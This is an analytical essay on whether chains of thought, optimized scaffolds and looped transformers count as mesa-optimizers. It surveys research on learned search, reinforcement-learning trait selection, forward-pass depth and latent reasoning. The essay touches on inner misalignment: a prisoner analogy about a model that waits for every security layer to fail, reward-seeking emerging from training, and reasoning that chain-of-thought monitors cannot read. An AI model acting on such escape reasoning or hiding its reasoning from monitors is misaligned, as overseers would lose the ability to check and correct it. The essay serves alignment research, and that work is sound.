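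In *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, Matthew Barnett argues that a system can pursue the wrong thing without search. He imagines a small network that has learned to move towards the nearest key in a maze because keys usually lead to reward. It only follows a heuristic, but it would keep collecting keys after they stopped being useful, much as a planner with the wrong goal would. Barnett also thinks that humans, the standard example of mesa-optimizers, don't meet the definition, since they usually weigh at most three or four alternatives and rely mostly on heuristics. He prefers the term "malign generalization", which covers any trained system that behaves so badly in use that complete failure would have been better.

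Shah also doubts that powerful AI systems will fit the 2019 definition. He strongly agreed with Barnett, though he pointed out that Barnett had written the post right after talking with him, so his agreement was not independent evidence. But at about the same time he wrote that humans "should count as mesa optimizers", apparently using the term more loosely.

In the discussion of Barnett's post, one participant defended the focus on explicit optimization with a story about three prisoners. Alice thinks about escaping all day. Carol never plans an escape, but she would walk out if she found an open door. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and spends the other hour working on an escape. Suppose the prison has five independent layers of security, each 90% reliable. Carol's chance of getting past all of them is $0.1^5$, or 1 in 100,000. Bob, like Alice, will look for a situation in which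 all five fail together, so the risk he poses is much closer to Alice's than to Carol's.

This is a good reply to anyone who measures optimization by its share of a system's behaviour, because a model that seldom searches could still be dangerous when it does. It is a weaker reply to anyone who uses a spectrum based on the ability to plan, because Bob would rank high on it.

A reviewer of the 2019 paper objected that it seemed to assume a trained network, however messy, has something like a program at its core, where researchers can expect to find a search algorithm. The reviewer thought this was false of networks and would also be false of human thought. A chain of thought fits the assumption better, because its steps are separate and in order, and if they actually determine the answer, they work somewhat like a program.

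The defence shows that it matters how a system reaches its outputs. Suppose two models solve familiar Game of 24 puzzles equally often, one by recalling answers and the other by writing out expressions and comparing them. The second, like Millidge's direct optimizers, is more likely to solve puzzles with unfamiliar numbers and to improve with extra time. A structural definition can express this difference even if its boundaries are vague. One participant in another discussion thought it was enough to point to standard optimization algorithms and say "stuff like that".

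But these two models differ in the structure of the loop, and their networks might be equally free of search within a single pass. The argument from prediction therefore supports a structural definition, but not one that counts only structure inside the network. Researchers may need to know both structures, because the loop's structure helps to predict what a model will do with more time, and the network's structure helps to predict which of its goals would survive a new prompt.

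## Whether training shaped the search

A mesa-optimizer is by definition an optimizer that a base optimizer found. Even if the sampling loop searches, training may have selected only a network that predicts tokens well, and not the search itself. Hubinger and colleagues write that mesa-optimization occurs when a model ends up optimizing "because it is instrumentally useful for solving the given task". For the sampling loop, that depends on whether a loop that searched did better in training than one that didn't.

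### What each kind of training selects

In pretraining, the network reads existing text and predicts each next token. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to minimize

$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

where $w_1, w_2, \dots$ are the tokens of the text. Suppose the text is a forum post in which someone solves a Game of 24 puzzle and writes "4+7+8+8 = 27, no". Training raises the probability of "no" at that point. The sampler doesn't run, and even if the network strongly expected some other token, its next prediction starts from what the person wrote. Nothing in this process depends on whether the network could have reached 24 by itself. A loop that searches therefore has no advantage in pretraining, because there is no loop, and any written search that the model produces later derives from people who wrote out theirs.

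In reinforcement learning on whole chains of thought, the loop does run. It writes a complete rollout $x$, a program checks the answer and assigns a reward $R(x)$, and training adjusts the weights to maximize the average reward

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}\left[R(x)\right]$$

The basic method moves the weights in the direction

$$R(x)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_t \mid c_{t-1})$$

averaged over many rollouts. This makes every token of a rewarded rollout likelier in its context, including tokens that contributed nothing. If rollouts that reject 8×4−8 for lacking a 7 end in valid answers more often than rollouts that accept it, the words "but no 7" become likelier. The reward never mentions checking or rejecting, but a loop that does them well earns more.

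In a hand-written scaffold, such as the one by Yao and colleagues, training shaped the model's proposals and judgements, but people supplied the search.

Even reinforcement learning changes only the weights, and the sampler stays as programmers wrote it. People who think only the network counts can therefore say that training found just a network that generates text that helps its later steps. The example of evolution in Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 paper suggests otherwise. Evolution selects DNA, which produces a brain only indirectly, yet they call the brain the mesa-optimizer. So the optimizer need not be the part that selection changes. The comparison is imperfect because DNA builds the brain, but the weights don't build the sampler.

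### Learning from written searches

People mostly publish their conclusions without their failed attempts, so ordinary text contains few complete searches. Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, tested what a model learns when its training text includes the failures. They used Countdown, a version of the Game of 24 in which the target varies. They ran twelve hand-written search strategies on 500,000 problems and recorded the steps, including dead ends and returns to earlier positions. Only about 57% of these records reached a solution. They then trained two small models from scratch, one on the records and one on only the optimal solutions to the same problems. The model trained on searches solved 51.27% of new problems, compared with 25.73% for the model trained on solutions.

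Neither model generated any rollouts during this training, so next-token prediction alone can produce a working search in a sampling loop. The model's search differed from each of the strategies, with overlap scores from 0.27 to 0.57 on a scale where 1 means visiting exactly the same states. The original programs had code to compute the result of each move, while the model had to do the arithmetic itself and made about two errors per attempt. But training did not select this search for its success, because the model was rewarded just as much for predicting records that ended in failure.

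A later stage of the experiment selected for success. In one version, the researchers had the model generate 100,000 correct records, trained it on them, and repeated the process until its score stopped improving. In another, they used reinforcement learning with a reward based on correctness and length. The resulting models solved 36% of the previously unsolved problems, including some that none of the twelve strategies could solve. By then, the search's own results had helped shape it, as had the programs the models had imitated.

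### Rewarding the outcome

In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning on chains of thought to a large model, DeepSeek-R1. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) credits this work with showing that a fairly simple algorithm could make search emerge in the text. The algorithm, GRPO, samples several rollouts for one prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Nobody programmed the search that R1 ended up with. DeepSeek also tried a hard-coded Monte Carlo tree search, but gave it up because a text can continue in far more ways than a chess game and the company found it difficult to train a network to judge unfinished texts.

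The search could still have been present before reinforcement learning began. Gandhi and colleagues studied this with two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which started with similarly low scores on Countdown. After 250 steps of identical reinforcement learning, Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%. The researchers used another language model to look for four behaviours in the models' text: verification, backtracking, setting subgoals, and backward chaining (working back from the target). Qwen already showed all four more often than Llama before any reinforcement learning.

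To test whether these behaviours caused the difference, the researchers trained Llama on worked examples before repeating the reinforcement learning. Examples that included backtracking let it match or beat Qwen. Examples of the same length filled with placeholder tokens left it at about 30–35%, so having more room to write was not enough. Examples that showed these behaviours but reached wrong answers worked as well as correct ones. Llama also caught up with Qwen after further pretraining on mathematical web pages filtered to contain more of these behaviours.

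Hubinger and colleagues described this kind of dependence in 2019 under the name "reachability". A training method that improves a model in small steps can find a search algorithm only if performance rises more or less steadily along the way. If a model almost never backtracks, training has few chances to reward backtracking and make it more common.

Pretraining supplied the behaviours, but reinforcement learning changed how often the models used them. In models that had seen examples of all four, it strengthened backtracking and verification and weakened the other two. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes such changes with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Leaving out changes that occur within a rollout type, the equation is

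$$\Delta \bar{s} = \mathrm{Cov}(w, s)$$

Here $s$ measures a trait, such as whether a rollout backtracks, and $w$ is the factor by which training multiplies that rollout's frequency, scaled to average 1. The trait becomes more common if it tends to occur in rollouts that training makes more frequent, even if the reward isn't defined in terms of it. In a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each, traits became more common if they correlated positively with reward and rarer if they correlated negatively.

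Suppose 20% of a model's rollouts backtrack, and 30% of those succeed, compared with 10% of the rest. Successful rollouts with backtracking then make up 6% of the total, and successful rollouts without it make up 8%. If the model learns to reproduce only its successes, it will backtrack in 6 out of 14 rollouts, or 43%. Another round with the same success rates raises this to 69%.

Reinforcement learning can also change what a search looks like. Early in training, Qwen wrote verdicts such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it listed attempts until one worked, apparently comparing them with the target without writing out the comparison. *o1 is a bad idea*, a forum post about OpenAI's first reasoning model, gives a reason to expect such changes. When someone only prompts a model to reason step by step, the text helps mainly through its ordinary meaning, because no training has taught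 the model to use it otherwise. Reinforcement learning rewards any pattern of tokens that improves the answers, including forms of self-prompting that a reader would not recognize. One commenter thought this would be limited in practice, since a model that backtracks relies heavily on its pretraining to decide what to try next.

### New abilities or likelier ones

In 2025 researchers disagreed about whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. Much of the argument concerned pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, this is

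$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a dispute over what reinforcement training adds. In its account, Yue and colleagues found that base models matched or beat their reinforcement-trained versions when $k$, the number of attempts per problem, was large, and concluded that the training mainly sharpens abilities the base model already has. Yuan and colleagues argued that it combines old skills into new ones. Sun and colleagues reported sudden breakthroughs on some problems and complete failures on others.

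Even if Yue and colleagues are right, training has shaped the search. Suppose it raises a model's success rate on a problem from 1% to 50%. Without that training, a program would need to sample 69 attempts to have the same chance of getting a right answer, and would then need a reliable way to recognize it. Training has built into the weights a selection that outside code would otherwise have to perform. The dispute is about where the parts of the search came from, which matters more for predicting what a model can do than for deciding whether a base optimizer selected the search.

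Shen and colleagues studied the question in chess, where a program can check every move. They pretrained models on human games, then trained them to write out a small tree of possible continuations before choosing a line. The researchers made these trees by merging continuations generated by a pretrained model and listing them branch by branch. Finally, they applied reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, rewarding the model only if it got every move of the solution right.

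On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves. The chance of solving a puzzle in one attempt rose substantially, but the larger models' chance of solving it in 16 attempts hardly changed and sometimes fell slightly. Shen and colleagues checked whether training had simply raised the move probabilities to a fixed power, much as Karan and Du's sampler does with the probabilities of whole texts. Training had sharpened the move probabilities on average, but by very different amounts in different positions.

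This suggests that the answer depends on difficulty. But the evidence for new abilities is weaker than it may sound. A move with a probability of 4% turns up at least once in 16 attempts about half the time, so the model could already find such a move, though not reliably.

Reinforcement learning also changed the written trees. The models considered more alternatives, proposed better moves, and were more likely to choose the best option they had written down. They did not look further ahead, and they still had trouble with lines of more than five moves. Pretraining remained important, since the models that predicted human games best also tended to score highest on puzzles after reinforcement learning. Shen and colleagues found the same link in a language model trained on mathematics, but they examined the changes to the search only in chess.

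### A model of when training favours search

Hubinger and colleagues offer a simple model of why training might produce a searching algorithm at all. Training has $P$ bits of optimization to spend, and the learned algorithm faces $N$ different tasks. When it runs, the algorithm can apply $x$ bits of search to the task in front of it. Finding an algorithm that can do this costs training $f(x)$ bits. Training spends the rest on tuning responses to particular tasks, and has to divide it among all $N$ of them. Each task therefore receives

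$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

bits in total, and the model assumes that training picks the $x$ that makes this largest.

Take $P = 1000$, $N = 100$ and $f(x) = 20x$. These figures are purely illustrative. The total becomes $10 + 0.8x$, because each bit of search takes 0.2 bits of tuning away from every task and adds 1 bit back. If a network can apply at most 5 bits of search within a single pass, it reaches 14 bits per task. If it can write tokens and so apply 50 bits, it reaches 50. Training has then spent its entire budget on the ability to search, since 20 × 50 = 1000, and has nothing left for tuning. With only ten tasks, the result is reversed:

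| Bits of search per task | Total with 100 tasks | Total with 10 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 5 | 14 | 95 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |

An extra bit of search is worthwhile only if it takes fewer than $N$ bits of training to produce, where $N$ is the number of tasks. With these figures, search becomes worthwhile above 20 tasks.

The result depends most on the assumption that every task needs a completely different response, so tuning for one doesn't help with the rest. But real tasks overlap: a language model that has learned to add for one puzzle can add in the next. The effective number of tasks may therefore be far smaller than the number of problems in the training set. Hubinger and colleagues also assume that the amount of training needed to learn to search does not depend on how many tasks there are. Their reason is that search is general, though they concede that the assumption won't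 be exactly true.

The advantage of 50 bits over 14 also comes directly from the example's limits of 5 and 50. The 2019 paper says only that limited computing power puts some maximum on $x$. The formula assumes that training finds the best value, but Llama's results on Countdown show that training may get stuck.

The model still helps compare kinds of training. Pretraining doesn't run the loop, so it gives no credit for search that the loop could do by writing more text. Reinforcement learning on chains of thought does give that credit. Pretraining on human text probably also lowers $f(x)$ for the reinforcement learning that follows, because a network that already writes "no" and tries again has less to learn. The formula has no penalty on running time, but Hubinger and colleagues expect such a penalty to favour ready-made heuristics over search. A penalty on long chains of thought would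 have that effect.

According to the paper, training on even a single maze could produce an algorithm that solves any maze. Training tends to favour simple algorithms, and if the maze is long enough, a general method for finding a path is shorter to describe than the full list of turns.

### Varied training

Research on reinforcement learning includes a similar idea about variety, but mainly about what models aim for. *Physics of RL*, a forum post, mathematically models when training produces a reward-seeker, a model that habitually reasons about how to obtain reward and acts accordingly. In each rollout, the model either does this or relies on know-how specific to the environment. Both approaches improve with use, and what the model learns in one environment partly carries over to others. If reward-seeking has an advantage in skill on average and carries over at least as well as the local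 know-how, adding environments makes it more common. With enough environments, it can dominate even if it was very rare at first.

The 2019 model is like an extreme case of this, in which tuning for one task doesn't carry over to others at all and the ability to search carries over completely. A reader of *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic probably generalizes well too, even though it isn't reward-seeking. By the same reasoning, variety in the tasks should favour any habit that helps nearly everywhere, and checking one's candidates seems to be such a habit. The model with $P$ and $N$ doesn't address whether the search then aims at reward or at what the user asked for.

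*Physics of RL* trains no language models and describes several of its own assumptions as unrealistic. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, which Teun van der Weij and colleagues published in December 2026, is more empirical. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers tested it on several training setups and models. The framework is meant to identify the pressures that make misaligned traits more common, so that developers can address the cause. Researchers could also treat backtracking or checking as a trait and measure whether more varied training selects for it more strongly.

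### Scaffolds and prompts found by optimization

Scaffolds differ in how much of the search their programmers specify. A survey by Lin, Sheng and colleagues (2024) contrasts two systems that repair software. Agentless follows a fixed sequence in which the model names files that may contain the bug, picks out the relevant parts and writes several patches. OpenHands gives the model a terminal and lets it choose each step. Programmers determined most of the search in Agentless, while the search in OpenHands depends much more on what the model learned in training.

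The survey mainly covers scaffolds whose final form no person wrote. Lin and colleagues treat the prompt, the tools and the surrounding code as parts of the system that an optimizer can train while the weights stay fixed. The optimizer is often a language model that reads records of what the system did, including error messages and users' corrections, and rewrites the prompt or the code. Lin and colleagues don't count tree search over a model's own text as a scaffold, because it uses no tools, but they note that other researchers have had language models design such procedures.

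An optimizer might start from the prompt "Make 24", try many variants, and keep the highest-scoring one, which adds an instruction to write three expressions and check each. Hubinger and colleagues describe a base optimizer as searching for algorithms that solve some problem, and they don't restrict it to adjusting weights by gradient descent. On that description, a base optimizer found this search. But an engineer could have typed the same prompt, and the model would have behaved the same way. Whether a system is an optimizer depends on its structure, but to be a mesa-optimizer it must also have been found by a base optimizer.

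Whether the search counts as mesa-optimization also depends on the optimizer's task. If the task is to design a better search procedure, such as an improved tree search, "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) would call the process meta-optimization rather than mesa-optimization. Mesa-optimization requires the search to appear because it helps with some other task, such as raising the score on a set of puzzles.

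There is also some reason to expect optimized prompts to contain instructions to search. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that evolution may have favoured general methods because DNA holds much less information than the brain it specifies. They call this an information funnel, and note that ordinary deep learning lacks one because it sets the weights directly. A prompt is a narrow funnel, since 500 tokens at 17 bits each hold at most 8,500 bits. That leaves little room for separate answers to thousands of tasks, but plenty for a general instruction such as "try several options and check them".

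Mikulik separated learned search from hard-coded search because programmers can see and control the objective of a search they wrote. An optimized scaffold is learned, but people can still read it and change it. Someone worried mainly about goals hidden in the weights could reasonably group it with hand-written code, but someone worried about search that nobody intended could not. Reading the scaffold may also not fully reveal what it does, because the prompt works only through the network. An optimizer that keeps whatever scores best may keep a phrase whose effect on the network has little to do with what it means to a person.

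## How much search fits inside one forward pass

Training can only produce a search that the network has the capacity to run. If a single forward pass can search well, a chain of thought may just extend an optimizer that already exists inside the network, and that network would meet even the strict reading of the 2019 definition. Otherwise, any serious search has to happen across sampling steps.

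### A fixed number of layers, each used once

In a standard transformer, a pass goes through each layer once, so the number of layers limits how many steps can build on one another. Vegesna and Dahal (2026) write in *Computational depth is all you need* that today's leading models have around 100 layers, the same as GPT-3 six years earlier. They say the labs scaled up written reasoning 10,000-fold over the same period. They add that many layers typically contribute very little to the prediction, so the useful depth is smaller than the layer count.

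A layer also can't pass information to itself. *Searching for Search* explains what this means for a network that evaluates several candidates in turn. Suppose a network has 40 layers and checking one candidate takes eight of them. The network could make at most five checks in sequence, with no layers left to propose candidates. It would also have to learn the checking procedure five times, because the weights in layers 1 to 8 can't run again in layers 9 to 16. NicholasKees and janus expect this to steer training away from algorithms that reuse a routine, and perhaps towards ones that guess an answer in the early layers and refine it in the later ones.

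These limits apply to the number of sequential steps, not to the total amount of work. Each layer applies the same weights at every position in the text. If ten candidates are already written in the context, one copy of the checking procedure can evaluate all ten at once, each at its own position, and later layers can pick the best. To evaluate ten candidates in parallel at a single position, the network needs ten copies of the procedure.

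One researcher ran a quick experiment with GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo. Each option was a number and a list of digits, such as (2, [3, 2, 1]). The option's value was the digit at that position in the list, counting from zero, so this one was worth 1. The models had to name the option with the highest value. Both did best when they could reason in writing. When they had to answer with a single letter, GPT-4-turbo had some success if the instructions came before the options, because it could work out each value as the option appeared. If the instructions came afterwards, the models had to do the whole search from memory in the last few positions, and neither could. But both also struggled to work out even one value from memory, so comparing the values may not have been the obstacle.

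### What extra tokens add

Complexity theory, which studies how much computation different problems require, makes the depth limit precise. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve. These circuits can add, multiply, sort a list and find its largest item, so they can choose the best of many scored options. Long chains of steps, where each step depends on the one before, are harder for them.

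Suppose five different cups stand in a row and a list gives $n$ rearrangements of them. Applying the rearrangements one at a time takes $n$ steps. A faster method combines them in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one remains. This takes $\log_2 n$ rounds, or 10 rounds for a list of 1,024. Under a standard conjecture, a model with a fixed number of layers can't handle lists of every length in one forward pass. The task becomes easy if the model can write down the order of the cups after each rearrangement, because each step then starts from an order already in the text.

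In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how a transformer's computational power grows with the number of tokens it writes before answering. Some of their results assume small changes to the standard design.

| Tokens written for an input of length $n$ | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems within reach of fixed-depth circuits |
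| About $\log n$ | Slightly more |
| About $n$ | Also anything that needs only a fixed, finite memory, such as tracking the cups |
| Up to a fixed power of $n$ | Every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

These theorems concern problems that grow without limit, so they imply little about a puzzle of fixed size. Four numbers in the Game of 24 allow only thousands of expressions, and a wide enough network could in principle check them all in parallel. Merrill and Sabharwal also showed, in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), that a number of layers proportional to $\log n$ is enough to track the cups, or to tell whether a path connects two points in a graph. Doubling the length of the list then requires only a few more layers, so a model with 100 layers might handle very long lists.

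The loop has a large advantage on problems with no known shortcut of this kind. A chain of 1,000 tokens in a 100-layer model allows up to 100,000 layer computations in sequence, compared with 100 in a single pass. In theory, then, one pass has room for a wide, shallow search, but not for one in which each of hundreds of attempts depends on the last. The theory doesn't establish what training produces.

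### Fitting a line and choosing a plan

An early candidate for optimization within a pass came from von Oswald and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. They gave small transformers pairs of numbers $(x_i, y_i)$ and asked for the $y$ that goes with a new $x$. One way to answer is to fit a line $y = wx$ by gradient descent on the squared error. Starting from $w = 0$, a single step of size $\eta$ over $N$ pairs gives

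$$w = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i, \qquad \text{so the prediction is} \qquad wx = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i x)$$

With the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), a step size of 0.4 and a new $x$ of 3, the prediction is 0.2 × (2×3 + 4×6) = 6, which is right. An attention layer can compute this sum directly, because attention compares the current input with each earlier one and adds up stored values weighted by the comparison. When von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of simplified attention on many such problems, the layer's predictions closely matched those of one gradient step. Deeper networks behaved like several steps of an improved version of gradient descent.

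Training had found something that works like an optimization algorithm, so there is a case for calling this mesa-optimization, as many people did. But it is very different from choosing a plan. The layer never compares two candidate lines, and it never computes the error that it reduces. It evaluates a formula that a mathematician derived from the error, so it is doubtful that the network explicitly represents an objective. The computation also only improves a prediction. A network that fits lines this way cannot work out what would happen if it took one action instead of another, and nobody could redirect it to a different goal by changing its input.

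### Look-ahead in games

Game-playing networks provide better evidence about plans. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner and colleagues studied the network of Leela Chess Zero, a program similar to AlphaZero, with its tree search switched off. The network is a transformer that treats the 64 squares as positions in a text. The researchers picked puzzles that it solved and a weaker network did not. They replaced the activations in Leela's network, one square at a time, with activations from a slightly altered board, and measured how much this worsened its choice of move. Replacing the activations at the square where the player's *next* move would land had a large effect, even though that move comes only after the opponent's reply. A probe, a small model trained to read information from the activations, predicted this later move with 92% accuracy.

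This is look-ahead, because the network uses a future move to choose the present one. It is weaker evidence of search, because the experiments found the moves of one good line, and a network could recognize that line from familiar patterns without comparing it with others. Chess training also rewards look-ahead at every move, while training to predict ordinary text does not reward it at every step.

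A clearer case comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily get them stuck. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) studied a small network that solves more levels when given extra steps to compute before its first move. They trained probes to read the network's future moves from its hidden state, and changing the hidden state along the directions the probes had found changed what the network did next. The network had also learned to pace in circles before difficult moves, which gave it more time to compute. Nobody programmed a search into it. But it runs its layers several times per move and keeps its hidden state between moves, and a standard transformer has no such recurrence within one forward pass.

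### Planning a rhyme

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic looked for similar behaviour in a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features (patterns of activity with an identifiable meaning) for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. The model normally wrote a line ending in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, it wrote a different line, ending in "habit", and when they inserted a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green".

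So the network held at least two candidate words that met a constraint, and the leading one shaped the words that came before it. This is closer to search than the chess result is, although the experiment doesn't show how the network ranked the two candidates. The plan was also simple, with just one word and a line that could plausibly lead to it.

Other studies suggest that planning of this kind has a limited range. In one, researchers trained models so that later predictions could not influence what the network computed at earlier positions. On an artificial task that required preparation, ordinary training clearly produced activations that were useful only later. On natural text, the results better fit the idea that whatever helps predict the next token also tends to help predict later ones. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu et al., 2026) looked for the final answer in the hidden states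 of models that were starting a chain of thought. It found an early "gist" based on pattern matching, not a precise plan. For tasks that combine several steps, a clear signal of the answer appeared only near the end.

### Answers without written reasoning

Another way to measure what fits into a pass is to make the model answer without writing anything first. Researchers often use "multi-hop" questions, which require recalling one fact to know which fact to recall next. For example, "What element has the atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died?" takes two hops.

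A correct answer may come from memory, if the training text contained the question or something like it. To avoid this, researchers can train a model on invented facts. According to *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models failed to combine two invented facts without writing out the intermediate step, but could combine an invented fact with a real one. The results therefore depend heavily on how the model learned the facts.

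In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt built questions from real facts that rarely occur together, and made sure guessing the most common answer would succeed less than 5% of the time. GPT-4 got 9.7% of two-hop questions right. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-hop and 34% of three-hop questions right, but every model was at or near chance with four hops. Models were better at adding up several independent facts than at following a chain of the same length, as we would expect if the number of sequential steps were limited.

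For those Gemini scores, Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question. Without these numbers, the model scored 46% and 18%. They contain no information about the answer, but they give the network more positions to compute at, which widens the pass without making it deeper. A model can therefore do better with a longer text even when the added text contains none of the reasoning.

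In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did much better on such questions. Subramani wrote 24 prompts, most of them new multi-hop questions, and compared Astra with an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. One series started from a capital whose airport is named after an inventor. The model had to count the letters in the inventor's surname and give the element with that atomic number. Each question in the series described the capital less directly than the one before.

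| How the question identifies the capital | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name (Belgrade) | 100% | 30% |
| Farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, on the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Each added lookup lowered Astra's accuracy, which suggests that the model was following the chain and reaching the limit of what it could do in one forward pass. Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol. Each question was sampled 20 to 50 times, and the questions were chosen partly because they were instructive.

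*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) covers a wider range of tasks. It measures a task's length by how long it takes people, and estimates the length at which the model succeeds half the time without written reasoning. The estimate is 15 to 40 minutes, but it is shaky. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, so the data barely showed where it starts to fail. The raw fit for the short-answer tasks gave 2.5 hours, with no useful upper limit. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks of tasks lasting 2 to 96 hours, assumed that Astra would fail all of them, and got 19 minutes. When a commenter asked what justified the assumption, the researchers replied that Astra already does badly on some much shorter puzzles, and that adding even three long benchmarks brings the estimate down to about an hour or less.

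The individual scores are more useful here than the total. Astra made no mistakes on a task that chains up to ten lookups, and got 77% of competition mathematics problems and 78% of chess puzzles right. But it solved only 31% of sudokus and 15% of KenKen puzzles, which are like sudoku with arithmetic. People solve both kinds of puzzle by trying a number, following its consequences and going back if it fails, so these puzzles resemble the written search in the Game of 24 more than a chain of lookups does. So a half-hour time horizon doesn't mean the network can do half an hour's worth of search. A person may need 30 minutes for a mathematics problem that the network solves mostly by recognizing what kind of problem it is.

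Written search still works much better on these puzzles, but we can no longer safely conclude from the gap that nothing important happens within a pass. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models which predict text better also reason better without writing out their steps, and that some changes to the architecture help too. If so, ordinary progress will keep increasing how much reasoning fits into a pass.

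### Running the same layers again

Astra's architecture may also explain part of the jump. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, describes reports that part of the model is a looped transformer, which runs its activations through the same layers more than once before producing a token. OpenAI researchers responded that the company had limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible. Raschka, who writes about model architectures, thinks the looping is highly likely but notes that OpenAI has not officially confirmed it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says the depth of computation in Astra is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

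Looping lets a model reuse a routine without learning a separate copy for each use. Raschka gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model that runs its 22 layers twice. It has a depth of 44 but stores weights for only 22 layers. Another model, Ouro, runs 48 layers four times, for a depth of 192.

For multi-hop questions, the return to early layers may matter more than the added depth. If a fact is stored in layer 10 but isn't needed until layer 30, a standard transformer can't go back for it, while a looped one can retrieve it on the next pass through the layers. Subramani suggests this as a reason for Astra's results, along with the loop's capacity to pass on far more information than one token could hold. Raschka attributes most of Astra's improvement to better training and data. Nobody outside OpenAI can test the two explanations separately, because that would require a version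 of Astra without the loop.

### A search with no words in it

Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, were able to watch a looped model at work. They used HUGINN-0125, an open model with 3.5 billion parameters. It has two layers at the start, a block of four layers that can run any number of times, and two layers at the end. Leaving out some detail, the computation is

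$$h_0 = P(x), \qquad h_i = R(h_{i-1}), \qquad p_i = \mathrm{softmax}\big(C(h_i)\big)$$

where $P$ is the opening layers, $R$ the repeated block, $C$ the closing layers, and $p_i$ the model's answer if it stopped after round $i$. Since the developers varied the number of rounds during training, the closing layers had learned to read the hidden state after any round. Cui and Ye could therefore follow the model's opinion through 30 rounds, a depth of 124 layers, without needing a separate probe.

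The model answered 260 questions, each with four possible answers shown in 25 different orders. At first it spread its probability fairly evenly across the answers. Then it began to favour one, often a wrong one that resembled the question, and either settled on it or switched to another. When asked what starfish are classified as, for example, it first favoured "fish" and then switched to "echinoderm".

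Cui and Ye counted a switch as backtracking only if the model preferred one answer for at least three rounds in a row, later preferred another for at least three, and ended with that one. This happened in 32% of cases. In 72% of these switches, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. They compare this with a chance level of 25%, but the abandoned answers in their results were all among the three wrong options. A third is therefore the fairer comparison, and 72% is still well above it.

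The benefit of backtracking is less certain. The model was 34% more accurate in cases with backtracking than in the rest, and Cui and Ye conclude that it does better because it revises. But the switch led to the right answer only 52% of the time, and they didn't block any switches to see whether accuracy would fall. Questions with one tempting wrong answer and one clearly right one might produce both more switches and more correct answers.

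The model also took longer on harder questions. It needed 54% more rounds to settle when the wrong answers were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated. (The abstract calls this a 54% shortening for the easy questions, but a drop from 1.54 rounds to 1 is about 35%.) When none of the answers was right, the probabilities stayed spread out for all 30 rounds.

This could be a search like the one in the Game of 24, with a candidate, a rejection and a second candidate. More simply, the network may add up evidence over the rounds, with superficial similarity having its effect early and knowledge about starfish later. The leading answer would then change without the network ever testing "fish" and rejecting it. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to find the evaluation in the activations and show that changing it changes the choice. The model also didn't have to come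 up with candidates, because the question supplied all four. Cui and Ye acknowledge that they studied one model on one set of multiple-choice questions, and that nobody has tested whether the same happens in larger models or in open-ended writing.

### How the three views classify a loop without text

If later work confirms that a looped model searches and scores its candidates by some standard represented in its activations, the model is a mesa-optimizer on the view that only the network counts. This is because the whole search takes place between reading the text and giving probabilities for the next token, and training produced the weights that carry it out.

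That verdict weakens one of the same view's reasons for excluding a chain of thought, which was that programmers wrote the sampler and the instruction to append each token. Programmers also wrote the instruction to run HUGINN's middle layers 30 times. If that doesn't disqualify the looped model, it can't disqualify the chain of thought either. The view would then have to rely on the fact that each token leaves the network as an output before it goes back in.

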